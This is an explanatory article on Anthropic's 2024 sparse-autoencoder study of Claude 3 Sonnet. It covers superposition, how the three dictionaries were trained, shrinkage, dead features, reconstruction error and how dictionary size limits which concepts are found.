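# Anthropic's sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet: the Scaling Monosemanticity project

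## What the project set out to test, and the ideas it rests on

In May 2024, a team at Anthropic reported an attempt to break the internal activity of a language model into parts that a person can understand. The model was Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized member of Anthropic's Claude 3 family. The team used sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few ingredients drawn from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) described three such autoencoders, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million ingredients, and found ingredients that matched recognizable concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience and security holes in computer code.

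Anthropic released Claude 3.0 Sonnet on 4 March 2024, and customers were using it when the report appeared on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site on 21 May. The team studied the finetuned model, which had gone through the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They did not disclose some details, including the model's size. They posted the report to the preprint server arXiv on 28 May 2026.

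The project belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain neural networks by examining their internal parts. Earlier studies had used sparse autoencoders on models too small for commercial use. The 2024 project tested whether the method would still work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

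A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token is represented by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

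*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its account of how transformers compute on this running vector, the residual stream. Layers only add to the stream, so halfway through the model it contains the summed output of everything in the first half. The numbers in it are one kind of activation, the general term for the values a network computes internally while it processes an input. Templeton and colleagues took their activations from this halfway point, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

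### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

A neuron is a single unit of an MLP layer, with one number as its output. In the best case that number would track one thing, and for some neurons it does. Many others respond to several unrelated things, so an observer learns very little from seeing one of them fire. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and they make it hard to read a network one neuron at a time, which is the obvious way to do it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that fires both for the faces of cats and for the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in a small language model trained for the study, which fires for a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

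The residual stream is harder still, since its coordinates have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment. If we multiply the residual stream vector by an invertible matrix $M$ and build $M^{-1}$ into the weights that read it, the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now means something different. So there is no particular reason to expect coordinate 17 of the stream to stand for anything.

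### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, the meaningful unit in a network is a direction in the space of its activations. Each concept has a direction, and the distance along it represents the concept's strength. If concepts with directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ are present at strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Directions are also a practical way to store concepts, because a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a concept stored this way in a single step. Only the storage has to be linear, and the network may still need a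 lot of nonlinear computation to work out that a concept is present.

The superposition hypothesis is that neural networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, a concept that is present also produces faint traces of others that are absent, which is called interference.

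Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to see how this can work. Draw three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart:

```
  bridges
       \
        \
         o-------- sarcasm
        /
       /
  Korean text
```

A concept's reading at a point in this plane is how far the point lies along that concept's arrow (the dot product), with negative values set to zero.

| Concepts present, each at strength 1 | Sarcasm | Bridges | Korean text |
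| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm | 1 | −0.5, so 0 | −0.5, so 0 |
| Sarcasm and bridges | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, so 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that appears alone is recovered exactly, but two that appear together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel completely. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each concept is absent most of the time. This is a reasonable assumption about text, where few tokens have anything to do with bridges, for example. If each of the three concepts appeared independently on one token in a hundred, two or more would appear together on about three tokens in ten thousand.

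The picture also suggests where mixed neurons might come from. Each concept has its own arrow, but the horizontal coordinate changes with all three concepts and the vertical coordinate with two.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks arrive at such arrangements through training. Each of their networks had to squeeze a list of made-up concept strengths, $x$, into fewer dimensions and then recover it by computing

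$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b),$$

where the columns of $W$ are the directions, $b$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They tried five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon.

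The reason is a trade-off in the loss, the error that training reduces. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2,$$

with $I_i$ the importance of concept $i$. The first sum shrinks as the network stores more concepts. The second grows whenever two directions overlap, and it grows enough that storing more concepts than dimensions never pays. With the ReLU, and with one concept present at full strength, the second sum becomes $\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$, and negative overlaps cost nothing. The triangle above is exactly this case, since each pair of arrows overlaps by −0.5. In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows overlap by about +0.31, so the network needs a negative offset to suppress the false readings.

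These results come from toy networks with invented data, and the paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." Researchers still disagree about this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, attributes mixed neurons to superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the early examples of such neurons, rejects that explanation in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now blames those examples on flawed architectures and weak tools, and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function.

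Other work also favours neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss. Bigger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each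 token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Nobody had these results in 2024. They apply only indirectly to the Sonnet project because its dictionaries describe the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. But they make it less clear that researchers needed to move from neurons to learned dictionaries at all.

### What a sparse autoencoder is for

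Even if concepts lie along directions, someone who wants to read the model still has to find those directions using only a large collection of activation vectors. In the two-dimensional picture, the vectors would be a scatter of points, most of them on one of three spokes, and the task would be to find the spokes. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. Recovering many unknown strengths from a few known coordinates is hopeless in general, but it becomes feasible when nearly all the strengths are zero.

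A sparse autoencoder is an approximate method of dictionary learning that takes relatively little compute. For each activation vector, it computes an activation strength for every direction on a long list, then adds the directions together at those strengths to rebuild the vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. Researchers don't specify what the directions should mean. The full learned set is the dictionary, and each direction in it, together with its activation strength, is a feature. Because features are products of training, someone has to check whether a given feature matches a concept that people can name.

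Bricken and colleagues chose this method over more powerful algorithms for two reasons. It can handle very large datasets, and a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot use. They had also tried a more direct approach, training language models without superposition, but abandoned it. A one-neuron example shows the problem. Suppose four mutually exclusive, equally common concepts each predict a different next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for one concept, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Ordinary language-model training therefore pushes the neuron to respond to two concepts, even without superposition.

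### From small models to Sonnet

Two groups had good results with sparse autoencoders in the autumn of 2023. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied them mainly to the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. To score a feature automatically, they had a language model read passages on which the feature was active, write a description, and use it to predict the feature's activation on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activation. In samples of 150 features, the features scored far better on average than the stream's own coordinates, random directions or two standard statistical decompositions. The lead shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. One feature was active only on apostrophes,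 and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect.

Bricken and colleagues followed on 4 October with a study of a one-layer transformer that had 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its MLP activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 in detail. It included features for Arabic script and DNA sequences. They argued that several of its features had specific causal effects and did not correspond to any single neuron.

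A one-layer model captures only shallow regularities, such as which nouns tend to follow "the" in a text about biology. Templeton and colleagues describe a major concern at the time that the method would not scale to the best models. The concern was partly practical, since a bigger model means longer vectors, more concepts to find and much higher computing costs. It was also scientific, because large models might work differently inside, and the technique could then fail no matter how much computing power it was given. Anthropic made the same distinction when it announced the Sonnet results, which it called the first detailed look inside a modern production model.

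### The six results

Templeton and colleagues listed six key results, which in plain words are these:

1. Sparse autoencoders work on a large model. Those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet yield features that people can interpret.
2. Scaling laws, meaning regularities fitted on small training runs that predict the outcome of bigger ones, can guide the training of the autoencoders.
3. The features are highly abstract. One feature can be active for the same concept in several languages and in images, and both for general talk about a thing and for an instance of it, such as an essay on security holes and a piece of code that contains one.
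4. How common a concept is bears a systematic relation to how large a dictionary must be before the concept gets a feature of its own.
5. Researchers can steer the model by changing its features. Anthropic soon gave the public a demonstration of this, called Golden Gate Claude.
6. Some features relate to safety concerns, among them deception, sycophancy (flattering the user), bias and dangerous content. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

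## How the three dictionaries were trained

Templeton and colleagues built the dictionaries by running text through Claude 3 Sonnet, recording the activations at its middle layer, and training three autoencoders to reconstruct those activations from a few features at a time. Most of the training method came from experiments on much smaller models, which the same team had described a month earlier in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes.

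### Collecting the activations

The text used to train the dictionaries resembled parts of Sonnet's pretraining data, from which the model first learned to predict the next token. It contained no images and no conversations in the human-and-assistant format that Anthropic uses for finetuning, although the model under study was a chat assistant. The team called this a superficial limitation and hoped to use more representative data later. The lack of conversations presumably made features specific to chats harder to find.

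Each token yields one vector of $D$ numbers, where $D$ is the width of the residual stream. The team shuffled the vectors so that each training batch would mix tokens from many documents. Collecting so many vectors from a large model takes substantial engineering. More recently, engineers modified the software that normally serves a model to users and collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*.

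Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They read the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so the autoencoder takes less compute to train and run. They also worried about cross-layer superposition. Nothing in a model's training forces a feature into a single layer, so several layers may each compute part of it, and an autoencoder trained on one MLP would capture only a fragment. The residual stream already combines the fragments from earlier layers, but those from later layers are still missing, a problem the team considered fundamental.

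In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI instead took GPT-4's activations from five-sixths of the way through the model. They wanted a late layer that had many features but was not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

In either case the dictionary covers one layer. Burget (2024) pointed out in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* that if Sonnet had 100 layers, covering all of them would mean doing the whole project 100 times. Templeton and colleagues thought that getting every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet.

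Before training, the team multiplied all the vectors by a single constant, chosen so that their average squared length is $D$. This was meant to make the training settings comparable between models. The training loss combines a squared error with a penalty that is not squared. If all the vectors were twice as long, the squared error would quadruple but the penalty would only double, so the same penalty setting would have half as much weight relative to the error.

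### The autoencoder and its loss

The autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into $F$ numbers, one for each feature in the dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a list of $D$ learned weights for feature $i$, and $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset. The encoder multiplies each coordinate of $\mathbf{x}$ by its weight, adds up the results, adds the offset, and replaces a negative total with zero. When the result is zero, the feature is inactive on that token. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

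$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, which also consists of $D$ numbers, is the learned direction of feature $i$. The decoder adds the learned vector $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ every time. Only active features contribute to the sum.

The autoencoders are shallow but large. Anthropic has not disclosed $D$, but if it were 4,096, a common width among mid-sized open models, the largest of the three would have about 275 billion weights.

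Training adjusts the weights and offsets to lower the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ stands for an average over the training vectors, and the double bars give the length of a vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the active features and multiplies the sum by the coefficient $\lambda$. Penalising the number of active features, known as L0, would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, and training requires a quantity that responds to small changes in the weights.

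The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's direction, and without this factor there would be a loophole. Take a feature with an activation of 10 and a direction of length 1. Now divide its encoder weights and offset by 10, and multiply its direction by 10. The feature is active on the same tokens as before and adds the same amount to the reconstruction, but its activation has dropped to 1. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalties are:

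| Encoder divided by | Activation | Length of direction | Contribution | Penalty without the length | Penalty with the length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 50 |

So training could push the simpler penalty almost to zero without making the dictionary sparser. Bricken and colleagues had prevented this by fixing every direction at length 1. The newer penalty lets the lengths vary, and Anthropic's team believed this was the most important change to the training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. After training, they rescaled each direction to length 1 and adjusted the encoder to compensate, so that a feature's activation equals the size of its contribution to the reconstruction.

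At the start of training, the directions are random and short, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, and the offsets are zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ rises from zero to its full value over the first 5% of the steps, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, falls to zero over the last 20%. A default run in the April notes has 200,000 steps with 2,048 or 4,096 vectors in each, for a total of about 400 or 800 million.

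The same notes report what different values of $\lambda$ do. These results are for dictionaries of 131,072 features, trained on the residual stream of a four-layer model:

| $\lambda$ | Active features per token | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

To measure the loss recovered, researchers replaced the model's real activations with the reconstruction. A score of 100% means the model predicts text as well as before, and 0% means it does as badly as when the activations are set to zero. A higher $\lambda$ results in fewer active features per token and a less accurate reconstruction.

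### Three sizes

For Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$ and three dictionary sizes, each a power of two. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

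The largest dictionary therefore has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many that do anything.

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. This means the squared error was at most 35% of what it would be if the decoder always returned the average activation vector.

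Three hundred features out of 34 million is about one in 110,000, but it's still a long list for a person to read for every token. Burget compared it with a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active features for most models. Joseph Bloom, who has trained and released open sparse autoencoders, answered that the right number might be high or might depend on model size, and that the weakest activations might contribute very little. He warned against treating the number as a target without knowing why.

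### Dividing the compute

The compute for training an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The team went through the data only once, so each step used new data. With a fixed compute budget, a larger dictionary is therefore trained for fewer steps and on less text.

To decide how to split compute between autoencoder size and training steps, Templeton and colleagues borrowed the scaling-law method from language-model training. They trained autoencoders with many combinations of the two, kept the other settings fixed, and found the combination with the lowest loss at each level of compute. As compute grew, the lowest loss fell approximately as a power law, $L \approx aC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so researchers can extend it to compute levels they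 have not tried.

The best number of features $F$ and the best number of steps $S$ also each followed a power law in compute $C$, roughly $F \propto C^{p}$ and $S \propto C^{q}$. Because compute is proportional to $F \times S$, $p$ and $q$ must add up to 1. The team found that the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so $p$ is a little above one half. They left the units off some plots, so the 0.6 used here is an invented value. If $p$ were 0.6, ten times the compute would allow about 4 times as many features and 2.5 times as many steps.

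The team swept learning rates separately at several compute budgets and found that the best rate fell approximately as a power law as compute grew. They extended that trend to the larger runs, tried a narrow range of values, and kept the one with the lowest loss. They also used the scaling laws to set the number of training steps for the 34M dictionary.

The team wanted a dictionary that people could understand, but had no direct measure of that. They used the training loss as a proxy, because dictionaries with a low loss at $\lambda = 5$ tended to have interpretable features and fewer dead ones. They wrote that they had "little confidence that it is optimal", and that another coefficient or a different objective might be better. They didn't know how to trade accuracy against sparsity, or how to recognise a good trade-off. They couldn't use the scaling laws to decide, because losses at different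 values of $\lambda$ are not comparable. According to the April notes, the team ultimately chose the coefficient by looking at which features were most useful in later analysis.

There was already some evidence that the loss, which guided the whole project, misses some differences between dictionaries. In some of the team's small runs, halving the number of features and training for twice as long, which uses the same compute, changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but cut the number of active features per token by 30%.

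Gao and colleagues also objected that a bigger dictionary has more ways to combine its features, so it can reconstruct the activations more accurately even if its features are no better. An infinitely large dictionary could contain a separate direction for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one feature at a time and explain nothing. They therefore called compute-optimal training "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders, because the purpose of training one is to get the features, not the reconstruction. They also trained dictionaries until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the 0.65th power of the number of features, so a dictionary twice the size needed about 1.6 times as much data. They thought that in practice training should stop somewhere between the compute-optimal point and full convergence.

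### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect that statisticians know from regression methods with the same kind of penalty: it makes every activation too small. Suppose that a single feature has a direction of length 1 and is present in an activation vector at strength $a$. If the autoencoder gives it an activation of $f$, the loss is

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

At $f = a$ the reconstruction is perfect, but a slightly smaller $f$ reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. The loss is lowest where its slope, $-2(a-f)+\lambda$, is zero, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. With a true strength of $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 5$, the best activation is 7.5, where the loss is 6.25 + 37.5 = 43.75, compared with 50 at $f = 10$.

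The penalty subtracts 2.5 from a feature's activation, regardless of its strength. A feature at strength 100 loses 2.5% of its activation, one at strength 5 loses half, and one at 2.5 or below drops to zero.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result and looked for the effect in Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original vectors. Frequent, weak features were suppressed most, although the simple derivation implies that how often a feature is active should not matter. To reduce the suppression, they froze the encoder and retrained the decoder without the penalty, adding a scaling factor for each feature. This lowered the squared error by about 9% and reversed about 24% of the damage that the reconstructions caused to the model's predictions.

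Templeton and colleagues thought that shrinkage significantly harmed their autoencoders, regardless of how many features the autoencoders learned or how much compute they used. They had tried a different penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for large activations. It improved their proxy measures but made the features less interpretable, and they didn't know why.

Later designs decide whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues did this by adding a gate to the encoder that switches each feature on or off, and they applied the L1 penalty only to the gate. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, this design removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active features for a similarly accurate reconstruction. Each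 training step took up to 50% more compute. In a blinded comparison, human raters found the features about as interpretable as those of the standard design.

JumpReLU is a simpler way to do the same thing. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design, which gives each feature a learned threshold. The encoder sets anything below the threshold to zero and leaves anything above it unchanged. Suppose a feature reads 10 when its concept is present and 2 when there is only interference. An ordinary ReLU encoder can remove the 2 only by lowering the offset, which also turns the 10 into an 8. A threshold of 3 removes the 2 and keeps the 10. The loss can then penalise the number of active features directly, and training uses readings close to the threshold to estimate how changing it would affect that number. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU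 gave more accurate reconstructions than the gated design at the same sparsity. It also had more features active on over 10% of tokens. These tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,072 features.

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the number of active features in advance. The main loss is only the reconstruction error, with no term that favours smaller activations.

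### Dead features

A dead feature tends to stay dead because its activation is zero on every token. A small change to its encoder weights usually leaves the activation at zero, which gives training no signal about how to improve the feature. About 22 million features in the 34M dictionary were dead, and the compute spent on them was largely wasted.

Some of these features may have been rare rather than broken. For example, a feature active on one token in 100 million has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens. But the scale of the problem was new. In April the team had reported that fewer than 1% of their features were dead, in dictionaries of up to a few million features, and that they no longer needed special methods to revive dead ones. They had also warned that their starting weights worked less well as dictionaries grew. In the Sonnet report, they expected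 better training to reduce the number of dead features.

Gao and colleagues showed that changes to training can keep most features alive. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their tests died. They started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, as Anthropic did, and added a second loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million features, only 7% were dead, which left about 15 million alive, more than in Anthropic's dictionary of twice the size.

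Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) later traced one cause of dead features to the activations themselves. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, they noticed that the same training setup left almost no dead features on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure. In some models, a few activation coordinates have large values that hardly change from one input to the next. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature that starts with a weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate gets +10 from it on every input and is always active, while a feature that starts with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and is never active.

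They measured the severity of this as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, the size of the average activation relative to the variation around it. For an encoder with a ReLU, they derived the share of features that are dead before training begins:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 samples. At $\gamma = 1$ the share is practically zero. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%, and it approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. TopK encoders can lose even more, because a feature also has to rank among the $k$ largest at least once. Subtracting the average activation before training cut the initial share of dead features on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

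Anthropic's recipe rescales the activations but doesn't subtract their average, which could have killed some of Sonnet's features. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the formula depends on the activations and not on the size of the dictionary. All three dictionaries used the same layer, yet the share of dead features rose from 2% to 65%. Slower recovery at the lower learning rates of the big runs might explain part of the difference. Simon and colleagues also trained autoencoders without dead features on every language model they tried.

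### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstructions miss up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. The missing part may be random noise, which would matter little, but it may also contain features that the dictionary has not learned, or structure that no sum of a few directions can capture.

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee published a test of sparse autoencoder reconstructions on GPT-2 small, an older open model. Gurnee replaced activation vectors with their reconstructions and, for comparison, with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. The reconstruction errors seemed to be concentrated where they most damaged the predictions, and Gurnee called them pathological.

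In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued that the comparison was unfair because purely random changes go mostly in directions that have little effect on the model. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so they repeated the test with random changes that had the same pattern of variation. These disturbed the predictions about as much as the reconstructions did, so the errors no longer looked pathological, although the result varied considerably between layers. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved activations step by step towards different targets and recorded where the model's output changed fastest. This happened at around step 41 for both real activations and reconstructions, and at around step 52 for random targets. They still found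 a small systematic shift, which they attributed to lost information.

Even ordinary reconstruction errors can make a model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions from their largest dictionary into GPT-4, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Yet the same dictionary scored 98.2% on loss recovered, the usual measure. That measure uses the model's loss with the whole residual stream set to zero as its baseline, and this damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. This is also a reason to be careful with the percentages in Anthropic's April notes.

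Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors directly in two families of open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They tried to predict each error vector from the original activation with a linear formula, which should be able to detect the contributions of features missing from the dictionary. The formula could predict about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. Shrinkage would also make errors predictable, but the predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, and the two directions matched only partly.

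As the dictionaries grew, the predictable part of the error shrank, as expected if larger dictionaries were learning the missing features. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant when the number of active features per token was fixed. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. To test whether the two parts differed, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the unpredictable part did modestly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its features were slightly less interpretable. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part is not just harmless noise.

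Gao and colleagues had seen a similar floor in their scaling curves, which fitted much better with a constant term for error that remains however large the dictionary becomes. Templeton and colleagues reported an approximate power law for Sonnet, but only over the range of budgets they tested, and a curve far above its floor can look like a power law. Engels and colleagues also tried a slower, more exact way of choosing the activations for an already trained dictionary. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. If Sonnet's activations behave the same way, a larger dictionary would recover more of the missing features, but some error would remain at any size.

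## How dictionary size limits which concepts are found

Claude 3 Sonnet can answer questions about a concept that has no feature of its own in any of the three dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues looked for such gaps and found that whether a concept has a feature depends mainly on how often it appears in text.

### Looking for a particular concept

They checked a dictionary for a given concept in three steps:

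1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token.
2. They took the five features with the highest activations and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responds to.
3. A human rater read the explanations and judged whether any of them named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature.

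Some of the rater's judgments were close. The rater rejected an explanation about mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman but narrowly accepted one about these physicists, "especially" Feynman.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs (roughly 19 of 32) in the 34M dictionary. This figure is approximate because the method would miss a feature that ranked below fifth or got a poor explanation, and would count a feature that covered only part of a borough. Coverage improved with each larger dictionary, so at least some of the gaps were due to size.

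### Common concepts come first

Chemical elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. To measure this, the team chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They picked concepts that can be expressed in a single word with little ambiguity, and counted how often each word appeared in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. The count was a plain word search, so the total for the metal lead, for example, included uses of the verb.

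In all four categories, larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature at a frequency consistently a little below one divided by the number of alive features. That frequency was slightly below one in a million tokens for the 1M dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the 4M dictionary, and one in 12 million for the 34M dictionary. A concept that appears once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably have a feature only in the largest dictionary. When the team multiplied each frequency by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

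*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a simple model of why common concepts are found first. The model assumes that each concept is either absent or present at strength 1. If a concept has no feature, each occurrence adds 1 to the loss. If it has one, the reconstruction is perfect and each occurrence adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which the model assumes is less than 1. A feature for a concept with frequency $p_i$ therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. Because this reduction is proportional to frequency, $N$ features lower the loss most when they cover the $N$ most common concepts.

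Templeton and colleagues speculated that Zipf's law explains the rest of the pattern. Under this law, which holds approximately for words, the $n$th most common item is $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. The rarest concept that a dictionary of $N$ features covers would then have a frequency proportional to $1/N$, as they observed.

A feature might be missing because Sonnet barely represents the concept, or because the concept was rare in the autoencoder's training text. It is unclear which, because that text was similar to Sonnet's pretraining text, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. If the second explanation is right, training the autoencoder on more text about the concept would help.

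### What it would cost to find everything

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive features, some 80 times as many as the 34M dictionary has. Training such a dictionary also takes more data. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute is proportional to features multiplied by data, so a dictionary 80 times as large would take about 6,400 times the compute. It would take even more if the share of dead features kept rising with dictionary size, as it had done steeply so far.

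Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a dictionary with no feature for a concept may still contain information about it, because several broader features can specify the concept together. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to pick out New York City. The borough test would miss a combination like this.

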